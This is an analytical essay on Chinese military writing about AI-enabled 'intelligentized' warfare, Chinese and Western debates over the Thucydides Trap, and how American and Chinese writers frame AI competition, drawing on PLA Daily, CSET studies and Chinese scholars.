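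Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu argued on PLA Daily's military forum pages (2021) that the time needed to observe, decide and act had fallen from about three days in the Gulf War to three hours over Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, when Azerbaijan fought Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones could find a target and strike it almost at once. Li, Zhang and Cao concluded that an advantage in battle would now last only moments. But they seem to be comparing different things. Three days is roughly how long American planners in 1991 needed to prepare a day's air strikes, whereas a drone's near-instant attack comes after somebody has planned the mission.

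If war moves this fast, commanders will need help from machines. Iida (2020), of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, found that PLA writers expected people and AI to share decisions, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Unmanned weapons would do most of the fighting at the front, while people moved to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns. Li Wei and Liang Xiaoping, writing on the same newspaper page as Li Shihua's group, wanted AI to act as an "external brain" in strategic war games. It would simulate the enemy and help judge the results, with people in charge of the assessment.

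PLA authors write about defending against drones as well as attacking with them. In July 2021 a contributor to PLA Daily used Nagorno-Karabakh to show that each side in a war needs to be able to do both. Azerbaijan's drones hit Armenian air defences and ground troops, and Armenia fought back with its own drones, mobile anti-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. Others recommended older methods. One article noted that the Yugoslav army hid its equipment in mountains and forests in 1999 and, according to the authors, kept 80 percent of its fighting strength through 78 days of NATO bombing.

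The contest over perception is the least familiar part of the theory. Li Shihua and colleagues expected armies to put less effort into destroying enemy troops and more into lowering their morale and confusing their commanders. As AI takes over more of the analysis, armies would also have to deceive machines, for instance by feeding them false data. The 2020 textbook addresses a similar concern about China's own forces in a new section on wartime political work, which tells officers to unify soldiers' thinking, control the news and guard against enemy efforts to encourage defections.

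PLA authors sometimes learn doubtful lessons from American operations. A March 2021 article in PLA Daily credited big-data analysis with finding Osama bin Laden in 2011, but American accounts give most of the credit to the CIA analysts who traced his courier.

The theory also conflicts with Party doctrine. The 2019 account of the stages called changes in equipment decisive, but a 2023 article in PLA Daily repeated the principle, familiar from Mao's *On Protracted War*, that people, not things, decide wars. The article used this principle to warn against the trap of fighting in the same way as the opponent, a useful warning for the PLA because it studies the United States so closely.

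### Ukraine and Iran

Russia's invasion of Ukraine complicated the idea that armies pass through the stages in order. About a year into the war, Zhao Xiaozhuo, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, stressed in *Evolving Forms of War* that warfare does not evolve in a straight line. He described mechanised warfare, which relied on tanks and aircraft, being fought at the same time as informatised warfare. Ukraine had benefited from the informatised kind, connecting its weapons with cheap drones and social media to destroy Russian equipment with precise strikes.

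Ukraine's early success partly supports the claim that a weaker army can gain from a new stage of warfare. But Ukraine had American intelligence and Western weapons, which China could not expect in a war with the United States. Russia also learned to use cheap drones in large numbers, so Ukraine's advantage did not last.

At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. On 3 March, China Military Bugle, an account affiliated with the PLA, posted lessons from the war, which Deepak (2026) discusses in *China's military lessons and strategic posture in the Iran war*. In April, a PLA Daily commentator called the war a "turning point" and the first in which an army had used AI throughout the cycle of operations, according to Liu Zhen (2026), in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*.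 The commentator urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) reports that by August PLA scholars had concluded the war showed China was already on the right track. They may be right, but officers who have spent years promoting intelligentization also have a motive to see it confirmed. RSIS's *150 Days of Iran War* (2026) found that other Chinese analysts were more critical of the United States and saw the war as evidence of weaknesses in Donald Trump's leadership, American military capabilities and the unity of American alliances. The two views are compatible, since American AI could find targets well in a war that still went badly for Washington.

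### What PLA authors worry about

PLA Daily promotes intelligentized warfare but has also published some of the clearest warnings about it. On 7 May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei argued in the newspaper that great powers would field AI they knew to be unreliable because none dared fall behind, and compared this arms race to the prisoner's dilemma. Several AI systems on the same battlefield could interpret it differently and cause accidents. An enemy would also try to hack them or corrupt their data.

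Xu and Yang explained how AI might lead to war. Faster decisions leave the other side less time to respond, so each side has more reason to strike first. Unmanned weapons are fairly cheap and keep soldiers out of danger, which makes war easier to choose. A drone sent to gather information may look like the start of an attack. They also feared that human supervision could weaken at every level from tactics to strategy, with misjudgements at the strategic level being the most destructive.

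Li Shihua's group had similar doubts and wrote their article to alert officers to the difficulties of intelligentized war. They warned that nobody can fully explain or predict what a machine-learning system will do, and that the risk grows with the system's autonomy. They added that commanders will have to act on incomplete information, with unclear rules of engagement. They also thought that if most of the fighting is between unmanned systems, people may not be able to control the consequences.

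Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang, who wrote for the same page as Xu and Yang, questioned the computer models that armies use to rehearse wars. They argued that simulations can help officers understand a problem, but can't reliably predict the outcome because war involves so much chance. They added that the most famous successful war games, including Japan's for Pearl Harbor and Midway, predated computers. Midway is an odd example of success because, according to a well-known Japanese account, the umpire put back into play some of the Japanese aircraft carriers sunk in the game. A few weeks later, the Americans sank four in the actual battle.

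Sam Bresnick's study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) suggests that such doubts are common. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and analysed the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 were by writers who had different affiliations or gave none. Across the 59 articles, most writers thought the United States was ahead, though many hoped AI would let China overtake it.

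Chinese military writers worried a great deal about data. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and exercises are a poor substitute because they lack the intensity of combat. Even data from real battles is hard to label because the enemy uses deception. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reports similar complaints in PLA media about data for generative AI.

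Other authors worried about getting information to the people who need it. Drones send back more video than military networks can easily carry, and an enemy can jam their links. Underwater vehicles can barely communicate over long distances. Some authors also said that Chinese sensors were worse than the best foreign ones, and that the PLA lacked common standards for testing AI weapons or connecting them together.

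Few of these articles discussed chips, because nearly all came out before the American export controls of October 2022, though a few called for more computing power and Chinese-made processors. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, later wrote that dependence on foreign chips constrained the most advanced applications, and doubted that the PLA had enough people with technical skills. Chinese firms have since trained large models on domestic chips, so China now depends less on foreign ones.

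Bresnick's method probably makes concern about escalation look more widespread than it is. He found the articles by searching for AI or machine learning together with words such as "deterrence", "strategic stability" and "weapon", and people who write about strategic stability tend to worry about it. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but researchers also recommend more research for other reasons. The sensor expert who described China's sensors as inferior was vice chairman of an industry alliance and wanted the government to fund sensor companies.

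Even so, Bresnick's study is good evidence that experts inside the Chinese system see many of the problems that American officers see, including problems with trust, data and secure networks.

### How much is borrowed?

PLA authors want to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting, an idea that comes from John Boyd, an American air force colonel. Jia and Wang call it the "Boyd cycle". In the PLA Daily in May 2020, Liu Weiqi recommended that the PLA learn to design wars in advance. Liu repeatedly cited American examples, including the Pentagon's 2014 plan to offset rivals' strengths with autonomous weapons and AI, and "mosaic warfare", the idea of combining many small units as needed.

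The two armies are also asking for similar equipment. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by CSET researchers, compares Chinese requests for large numbers of small, cheap drones with Replicator, a Pentagon programme to buy thousands of them. Other requests looked much like an American project to connect the sensors and weapons of every service through AI. Some of this resemblance would exist without copying, because both armies have more sensor data than their officers can read and expect to fight each other across an ocean.

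Pentagon analysts developed their own theory of a "revolution in military affairs" in the early 1990s, partly from Soviet writing, including Ogarkov's. Chinese officers then adopted the American version after watching the Gulf War. The idea that warfare moves through stages has an older Marxist background, since it explains the way armies are organised by the tools they use, much as Marx explained societies.

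Chinese theory differs from American theory most in its attention to politics. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, the PLA wants systems that can identify the political views of foreign populations, predict unrest and influence what an adversary believes. The American projects the article describes concentrate more on planning and targeting. American policy also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of AI weapons, while the PLA may be tempted to use AI in place of inexperienced officers. That would go against the arguments in PLA Daily, but outsiders don't know how much influence those arguments have.

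### From doctrine to capability

Published doctrine is fairly good evidence of what the PLA will try to buy. The 2020 textbook called for intelligentized equipment. At the Victory Day parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous jets designed to accompany piloted aircraft, though a parade can't show how well this equipment works.

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. The PLA wanted software to find American ships and submarines, make deepfakes and forecast political events. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

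Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of rapid experiments, and the absence of any major weapons system from the collection fits that reading. A request shows only what someone in the PLA wanted. CSET researchers separately counted 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded in the same two years, so suppliers did take on a good deal of AI work, though a contract can still produce something nobody uses. Other researchers would have trouble checking the 9,000 requests, which are no longer online and are not cited individually in the report.

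Because of secrecy, these sources could understate or overstate the PLA's capabilities. The PLA is unlikely to publicize its most advanced projects, and many of the people who write about its weaknesses have never seen those projects. But secrecy can also hide failures. Ogarkov's writings predicted very well where warfare was going, but they were a poor guide to what Soviet forces could do.

It is even harder to learn from doctrine whether Chinese commanders would follow an AI system's advice in a war. *China's AI Arsenal* says that China's leaders want such systems partly because they do not trust the PLA's chain of command to cope with a fast-moving conflict. An officer with no combat experience might accept an AI system's recommendations too readily. Bresnick warns that soldiers who distrust the system may instead not use it at all.

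## Chinese replies to the Thucydides Trap

Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned in PLA Daily that fast, cheap AI weapons could give each side a reason to strike first. Their warning fits an older argument about rising powers, which the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison calls the Thucydides Trap. Thucydides, the Greek historian of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC), wrote that the growth of Athens and the fear it caused in Sparta made war inevitable. Allison applied the idea to China and the United States in 2012 and expanded it in his book *Destined for War* (2017), where he supports it with a count of historical cases.

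In the Thucydides Trap, a rising power grows stronger and expects more influence. The ruling power becomes afraid and tries to protect its position, for example by building up its forces or restricting trade. The rising power sees this as an attempt to hold it down and responds in kind. By then a quarrel between smaller states can start a war that neither power wanted. In 433 BC Athens agreed to defend Corcyra, now Corfu, against Corinth, an ally of Sparta, and two years later Athens and Sparta were at war. Allison does not think such wars are certain. In a talk in Beijing in March 2024, published by Pekingnology, he described the Peloponnesian War as "almost inevitable", although the best-known English translations of Thucydides have no "almost".

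### What Xi means by the trap

*Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap* (Zichen Wang, 2024) traces how Xi has used the phrase. In an interview published in January 2014, Xi said that everyone should work together to avoid the trap. In Seattle in September 2015, he denied that it existed but added that great powers could create one for themselves by repeatedly misjudging each other. In October 2023, he told visiting American senators that it was "not inevitable". In May 2026, he asked Donald Trump whether their countries could overcome it, according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026). He answered the question himself at the White House on 24 September, saying "The Thucydides Trap can be overcome" in the English version of Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

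Denials that the trap exists and talk of overcoming it have coexisted for years, although the second wording implies that there is a trap and so looks like a retreat from 2015. The verb Xi used at the White House, 跨越 (to step across), also implies that there is something to cross. In December 2017, People's Daily devoted a full page to dispelling the "myth" of the trap, yet one of the page's contributors wrote that China and the United States could overcome it. On the eve of the May 2026 meeting, Botswana Daily News' *Why Xi rejects major-power rivalry in China-U.S. ties* (2026) repeated the denial. Xi's position has hardly changed. He holds that misjudgement causes the danger and that leaders can avoid it. The National Interest's *The U.S.-China 'Thucydides Trap'* observed that he sounded like a constructivist, a scholar who thinks that states' beliefs about each other help decide whether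 they fight.

Observers disagree about Xi's motives. The former British diplomat Charlie Parton thinks Beijing likes Allison because he is an eminent American whom it can quote to show that the United States wants to contain China. Zichen Wang replied that Beijing was doing "damage control" on a theory it feared would mislead Americans. Wang disclosed that his employer, a Chinese think tank, had just published a book of conversations with Allison. The Lowy Institute, in Australia, sees Xi's question to Trump as a way to blame the United States in advance for any escalation, since China would already have offered to avoid the trap. In *Transcending the Thucydides Trap in Beijing*, written for the state magazine Beijing Review, Powell (2026) calls the question an invitation and denies that Xi was hinting at American decline.

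Chinese diplomats' use of the phrase supports the Lowy Institute's reading. In April 2024 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, appeared with Allison at Harvard. He said China was willing to navigate around the trap, then asked, "Is the US side also ready to do so?" (Chinese Embassy in the US, *Why should we still jump headlong into the 'Thucydides trap'*, 2024). At the same event he compared fair competition to a race and unfair competition to wrestling, and accused Washington of "bullying" Chinese companies with sanctions (Chinese Embassy in the US, *What the US side is having in mind is not competition*, 2024). Xi used the same comparison at the White House in 2026 but left out the accusation.

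China's official alternative to the trap is the "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xie (2026), in *Remarks by Chinese Ambassador to the United States Xie Feng*, described it in July as one in which the two countries mainly cooperate, limit competition, manage their differences and can expect peace. He also named Taiwan as the first of four red lines. The formula has resolved little so far. Gerui Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, found that the September summit brought no breakthrough on trade or AI.

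### Cai Cuihong: AI feeds the rivalry and restrains it

Cai Cuihong, a Fudan University specialist on American technology policy, argues in *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?", 2025) that AI strengthens ordinary power politics but also makes it harder for great powers to choose war with each other. The paper appeared in the journal *World Political Studies* (世界政治研究).

Cai begins the first part of the argument with resources, citing a Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025 that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power, China 14 percent and the European Union 4.8 percent. American private investment in AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024, almost twelve times China's $9.3 billion. American institutions produced 40 notable models that year and Chinese ones 15, although the gap in performance had nearly closed. China held about 60 percent of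 the world's AI patents, but other inventors cited American patents far more often. In an August 2026 interview with Guancha.cn, Cai said American private investment had grown to about 23 times China's in 2025, but cautioned that the figure leaves out Chinese government funds.

One of Cai's military figures is less reliable. Cai writes that the US government's AI contracts grew by almost 1,200 percent in about a year, to $4.6 billion in August 2023. That figure comes from a study that totaled the contracts' maximum potential value, which can be far more than the government spends.

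Rules are the next source of power. If a country's technical standards and safety tests spread abroad, its companies gain customers and its values spread too. Cai contrasts the American approach of voluntary standards and company promises with the European Union's AI Act and with China's 2023 regulation of generative AI, which Cai calls the first of its kind. The last source is control of narratives. Algorithms that choose news or answer questions reflect the assumptions of the people who built them, and whoever defines "safe" AI can make a rival's systems look dangerous.

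Cai then lists four ways in which AI makes the trap worse. It can shift the balance of power within years, while earlier technologies took decades. Both sides also have to guess at each other's AI capabilities, because nobody can inspect a rival's unreleased model from outside, whereas American and Soviet officials could count each other's missiles. Each government also fears that it has little time to act, Washington because it might lose its lead and Beijing because export controls might lock it into second place. Finally, software for delivery routes or medical images can have military uses, so even civilian progress looks threatening. Cai uses RAND's phrase "first-move instability" for the pressure to strike first that Xu and Yang also feared.

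Cai identifies several restraints on these dangers. No country can make advanced AI alone. American chip designers rely on Dutch and Japanese suppliers and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. China refines rare earths, packages and tests chips, and is a huge market. A war would damage all these businesses. Deepfakes, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI also threaten both countries, which is why both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023. Researchers in both countries share code, papers and tests, so they know more about each other's work than their governments do. Power is also spread among so many companies and fields that no government could easily monopolise it.

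Cai calls the result "symbiotic rivalry" (共生性竞争). The two countries compete hard inside a system that both depend on, and their need to keep it working limits how far they can go. Cai traces the phrase to a review in *The Economist* of Niall Ferguson's account of Chinese and American finance. Ferguson and a colleague had coined "Chimerica" for the arrangement in which Chinese savings financed American spending. By 2009 they were writing about its end, so it is a weak precedent for symbiosis.

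Cai ends the article by advising China to develop its own chips, models and data systems, promote its standards through the United Nations and the Belt and Road Initiative, and take a larger part in international research and open-source projects. The advice to develop its own technology conflicts with Cai's theory. If dependence on American technology makes conflict too damaging, a China that no longer needs that technology will have less reason for restraint. Cai could answer that one-sided dependence is dangerous because it tempts the stronger side to exploit it, and that a China with its own chips might feel less threatened and have more to trade. That would make self-reliance stabilising up to a point, but Cai does not say where that point is.

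### Yan Xuetong: leaders decide

Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, probably the Chinese international relations theorist best known abroad, gives less weight to technology. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), he argues that a rising state overtakes the dominant one when its leaders are better at carrying out reforms. He expresses a state's total capability as (military + economic + cultural) × political. Because political leadership multiplies everything else, bad leaders can waste a great deal of wealth and weaponry. The Soviet Union is a fair example, since it still had its army and factories when it collapsed in 1991.

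Yan's theory also bears on whether a state's rise leads to war. He classifies governments as inactive, conservative, proactive or aggressive. A rising state with an aggressive government uses force, while one with a proactive government gains support through reform and alliances. Yan wants a leading state to keep its promises and apply the same standards to friends and enemies, an ideal he takes from ancient Chinese thinkers such as Xunzi. He has long argued that China should form alliances, which official policy rejects.

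Yan thinks technology has changed what China and the United States compete over. In *Bipolar rivalry in the early digital age*, Yan (2020) dates the start of their rivalry to 2019 and says that ideology does not drive it as it drove the Cold War. He says that digital technology offers new ways to protect a country, make it richer and win foreign support, and that cybersecurity is becoming the core of national security. In *Avoiding War, but Always Worried*, Yan (2021) asked whether the rivalry amounted to a new cold war or an "uneasy peace". He had used "uneasy peace" since 2019 to describe a world in which nuclear weapons deter the great powers from fighting each other directly, but tension and smaller conflicts continue.

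Yan and Cai therefore explain peace differently. In Yan's account, peace would survive the loss of shared supply chains because nuclear weapons would remain. But his theory depends heavily on the quality of leaders, which is hard to judge while they are in office. Observers can see whether a government is reforming, but may not know for twenty years whether the reforms made it stronger. Yan has also become gloomier, and in *An Era of Regression in International Politics* (2023) he describes international politics as moving backwards. If leadership decides the outcome and is getting worse, his theory gives little reason for optimism.

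### A Chinese case for pessimism

Ziyuan Wang (2025), in *Data Flows Meet Great Power Politics*, argues that a "digital security dilemma" is emerging between China and the United States. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe, even if neither plans to attack. The dilemma is similar to the fear in Allison's trap, but it does not require one side to be overtaking the other. Wang teaches at China Foreign Affairs University, which trains Chinese diplomats, and the argument is more pessimistic than the position those diplomats repeat.

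Recent data policy fits Wang's description. In 2021 Chinese regulators investigated the ride-hailing company Didi days after it sold shares in New York, partly because they feared foreigners might get its data. In 2024 the US Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and in 2025 the Justice Department restricted sales of Americans' bulk personal data to China. Both governments described their measures as defensive.

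Cai accepts much of this and applies the same term to export controls. In Cai's account, Washington restricts chips to reduce a risk, Beijing sees an attempt to gain an advantage and develops its own chips, and Washington becomes more anxious. Wang and Cai differ mainly on whether anything will stop the cycle.

### Trade did not prevent 1914

In the 2017 People's Daily feature, Huang Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences denied that the trap was a law but considered it a useful warning. He noted that Western scholars were asking how the First World War had happened. That war is the best-known objection to theories that trade prevents war. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, and London insurers covered much of the German merchant fleet, yet the two countries went to war in August 1914.

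British planners had even seen this dependence as a weapon. The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* (2012) that the Admiralty meant to use Britain's control of shipping, finance and communications to wreck the German economy quickly. Cai's article cites a modern version of this idea from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who show how a government that controls the hubs of a network can cut off its rivals. Cai uses it to explain American power over chips, but later treats the same supply chain as a cause of restraint. The supply chain can be a source of both power and restraint, depending on which side would lose more if it were cut.

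*Trading on Preconceptions* (2012), by Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu, offers a good reply to the 1914 objection. It argues that the war began among Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, which were not close trading partners, and that alliances then drew in Britain and Germany, whose economies were much more connected. Trade may have helped the western powers settle earlier crises. This reply defends Cai's theory but also exposes a weakness in it, because a crisis over Taiwan could draw in the United States in a similar way.

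The case of Japan in 1941 is harder to answer. Japan bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade prevents war only while governments expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, dependence gives them a reason to fight before they get weaker. By this argument, Cai's case depends on whether governments expect the technical ties to last.

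### The ties that both governments are cutting

The United States and China are mostly moving away from interdependence. Cai's main evidence that Washington accepts it is a report in which the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned that a complete break with China would deprive American universities of scarce talent and disrupt efficient supply chains. But the commission published the report in March 2021, nineteen months before the chip controls, and also recommended cutting ties in selected areas. In the Guancha.cn interview, Cai said that Washington might exclude Chinese models without formally banning them, for instance by restricting the American companies that host them. Beijing, for its part, has turned down Nvidia's weakened chips and proposed export controls on its own AI technology.

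Supporters of interdependence can point out that ordinary trade has survived. In the China Daily article *Substantial ballast*, Jin Zhen (2026) emphasises that two-way trade stayed above a trillion yuan even under very high tariffs. A trillion yuan is a low threshold, since trade was nearly five trillion in 2024 and about four trillion in 2025. Trade in goods such as soybeans and toys also does little to connect the two countries' AI industries.

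Rare earths are better evidence for Cai. When China restricted exports of these metals in 2025, some Western car factories had to stop work. China announced much wider restrictions in October. Within weeks, after each side had shown that it could hurt the other, China and the United States agreed to suspend their latest controls for a year. The truce fits symbiotic rivalry well, but both governments also took the dispute as a reason to become less dependent on each other, so the same pressure may not work for long.

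### Shared danger and shared research

A shared danger restrains two governments only if both believe in it and each thinks the other does too. Official Chinese statements are encouraging. A June commentary in People's Daily (2026) said that the greatest interest China and the United States share in AI is that it benefit humanity, and noted that each had co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. At the White House, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. But when Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing AI development that month, Chinese commentators mostly saw it as an attempt to protect America's lead.

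Nuclear weapons were an easier case for agreement because everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and satellites could check whether the other side was complying. An AI agreement would be harder to verify because, as Cai points out, AI is difficult to measure. Cai seems aware of this problem, and in 2026 suggested starting with cooperation that does not require either country to reveal its core technology. The two governments could report serious accidents to each other, agree on ways to test models for biological and chemical dangers, and promise not to use AI against hospitals or power grids.

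Technical communities may be the weakest restraint. Cai concedes that nationalism can divide them too. Before 1914, European scientists studied in one another's laboratories and met at international congresses, but in October 1914, ninety-three German scholars, including the physicist Max Planck and the chemist Fritz Haber, signed a manifesto defending their country's conduct in the war. The Cold War is a better precedent. At the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, Soviet and Western scientists discussed how to verify a nuclear test ban, and the governments agreed on a partial one in 1963. The scientists helped because their governments were willing to listen.

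### What Cai can still claim

Cai's best defence is that the article claims only that conflict is not inevitable. Neither 1914 nor 1941 refutes that, especially now that both countries have nuclear weapons. Allison agrees that war is not inevitable. He and Cai disagree about how likely it is, and Cai lists forces for and against war without estimating which are stronger.

Most of the restraints Cai describes guard against a deliberate war, but the Thucydides Trap often leads to war through misjudgement. A government that calmly considers starting a war will think about lost trade and broken supply chains. These losses may matter much less in a crisis that lasts a few hours, when commanders can't tell what the other side's AI is doing and fear losing their own weapons if they wait.

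In the interview with Guancha.cn, Cai said military miscalculation was the most urgent subject for talks and wanted both countries to affirm that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed on that principle in November 2024, but with no way for either side to verify the other's compliance.

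## How Chinese and American framings differ

Chinese leaders often respond to Graham Allison's Thucydides Trap, but American officials seldom mention it when they discuss AI. American officials usually describe a race, and they take most of their comparisons from the period between the start of the Manhattan Project in 1942 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991. Chinese writers draw on the same decades, but from the perspective of a country that was poor and under embargo.

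### Race, Sputnik, Manhattan Project, Cold War

The Trump administration released its main AI policy document, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the plan's statement that "the United States and its allies" must win. The plan compares AI with the space race, which Americans won by walking on the Moon in 1969, but it names no comparable goal for AI. It hardly mentions AGI and instead predicts that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economically and militarily. A country could lead such a contest one year and trail the next. Trump's own statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), makes winning sound more final.

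The Sputnik comparison refers to the surprise of 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and many Americans who had assumed they were ahead decided they were behind. In January 2025, as Liu and Widder recount, the Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's R1 model AI's "Sputnik moment". Xinhua greeted the same model with 横空出世, an idiom from a poem by Mao that Liu and Widder translate as "arrival out of nowhere". The investor Kai-Fu Lee had already applied the Sputnik comparison to China in *AI Superpowers* (2018), where he wrote that China's Sputnik moment came when AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the best human players of Go.

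The American reaction to Sputnik shows how hard it can be to judge who is ahead in a technological rivalry. The launch led Congress to spend more on science teaching, but it also fed a belief that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs showed the next year that the United States had more.

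Liu and Widder think that talk of an AI race sustains itself. Officials cite the race to justify data centres and export controls, then treat both as proof of the race. Even the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 led American officials to conclude that the country had to build faster. This account explains well why the language persists, but it doesn't show that the race is imaginary, since governments can exaggerate a rivalry that exists.

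The Manhattan Project comparison comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The closest program so far is the Genesis Mission. Trump launched it in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project, but it is meant to help scientists at the national laboratories use AI.

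Chinese authors admire China for building an atomic bomb in 1964, after other countries already had one, whereas the American comparison to the Manhattan Project is about getting there first. The project's history is less encouraging than the commission's wording suggests. Many of the scientists believed they were racing Germany, but late in 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that the Germans were far from building a bomb, and the project continued anyway. After the United States built the bomb, it was the only nuclear power for four years, but during that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

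*No Substitute for Victory* (2024) makes the fullest case for the Cold War comparison. In it, Matt Pottinger, an adviser in Trump's first administration, and Mike Gallagher, the first chairman of the House Select Committee on China, argue that the United States should try to win its cold war with China rather than manage it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used similar language about AI that year, warning that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum).

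Dario Amodei of Anthropic has offered a more hopeful version, suggesting that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a durable advantage and an "eternal 1991" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). The Chinese Communist Party associates 1991 with the Soviet collapse, so a Chinese official who already suspects that American proposals on AI safety are a form of containment would find support in that phrase.

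Some Americans want a comparison other than the Cold War. *Analogy and Strategy*, an essay in American Affairs, attributes the Cold War analogy's appeal partly to senior politicians being old enough to remember that period. It proposes instead the rivalry between Britain and the United States from 1901 to 1910. American iron and steel output was only slightly ahead of Britain's in 1890 but nearly three times as large by 1914. But in 1906 the United States had 15 battleships to Britain's 61, so the two countries competed mainly for markets. That rivalry fits the trade in AI models better than the Cold War does. However, China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships, so it is a much better armed challenger than the United States was.

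### AI as an instrument of empire

In an October 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which appeared in Chinese on 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) three days later, Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt call AI an imperial technology because a few companies in two countries control it and everyone else depends on them. They argue that Britain ruled less through its colonies than through coaling stations, canals, telegraph cables and the pound, and that chips, minerals and models now serve the same purpose. A government that runs public services on a foreign model can't inspect it, and a business built on one may face a higher price or lose access overnight. Poorer countries supply much of what AI needs, including Congolese minerals and Kenyan workers who label data for a few dollars an hour.

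Unlike Aschenbrenner, they don't reserve the flattering role for the United States. They do say that China built its AI empire deliberately, starting with the State Council's 2017 plan, while the American one grew out of private capital, light regulation and improvised export controls. That overstates the plan's role in companies such as DeepSeek, which a hedge fund financed. They also think the contest may depend more on who can afford it than on who reaches AGI first, which is close to Feng Zhaokui's warning about the Soviet arms race.

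The Chinese translators at IPP Review, a publication of a Guangzhou think tank, begin their introductory note with their own examples of technologies that held large states together, including Roman roads, the canal that carried southern grain to the Sui and Tang capitals, and European cannon. They then tell readers to be critical of the label "empire" for China, which they say has an obvious Western cultural background and ideological bias. They still recommend the essay for its analysis of how technology changes power inside Western countries, and as a guide to what those countries may do next.

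The translators are a little inconsistent about the word. In their own introduction, they say the Sui and Tang canal had a certain "imperial" quality (帝国属性), so they seem to object to the label mainly when it is applied to China today.

### The two literatures side by side

The table compares Chinese official and establishment writing with American writing that treats AI as a contest with China. Both columns are simplified and have exceptions, such as Jeffrey Ding, an American who writes about diffusion, and Jin Canrong, a Chinese scholar who set a ten-year deadline.

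| | American writing | Chinese writing |
|---|---|---|
| What is being won | Military and economic superiority; control of global standards | National revival, higher productivity, secure supplies, a larger say in the rules |
| Finish line | AGI or superintelligence for many authors; none in the Action Plan | None, though official plans set targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| Time scale | Months to a few years | Ten years to several decades |
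| Main actor | Private laboratories, helped by the government | The Party and the state, directing or encouraging companies |
| Favoured past case | The Manhattan Project, the space race, the Cold War | Missed industrial revolutions, the bomb and satellite programme, Mao's wars |
| Feared failure | China gets there first and dominates everyone else | Foreigners cut China off, and it falls behind and suffers again |

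Chinese and American authors both assume that a lead in technology turns into a lead in power, and both describe their own country as the one in danger. Americans fear losing a position they hold and Chinese fear a repeat of the nineteenth century, so both can present almost any measure as defence. They also share some favourite historical examples. Ferguson and his co-authors use the late Qing's failure to industrialise as an example of imperial decline. Both literatures treat poorer countries mainly as markets. Di Dongsheng wants the data and money of six billion people, and the Action Plan has a programme for exporting American AI to allies and partners.

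### Is the race a Western story?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count a country as racing to AGI only if its decisions about advanced AI are mainly meant to get AGI before anyone else. They add that a race needs an end, and point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race. For them, the end of an AGI race is a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

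Amadori and colleagues describe how AGI might produce such a lead. AI first takes over AI research, so the leader improves faster and the gap keeps growing. The leader then uses its systems to design weapons and defences that rivals can't match, and could easily disarm those rivals, perhaps even if they have nuclear weapons. Few Chinese official texts contain anything like this argument. Without that argument, being a few months behind is a commercial problem that a country can fix later.

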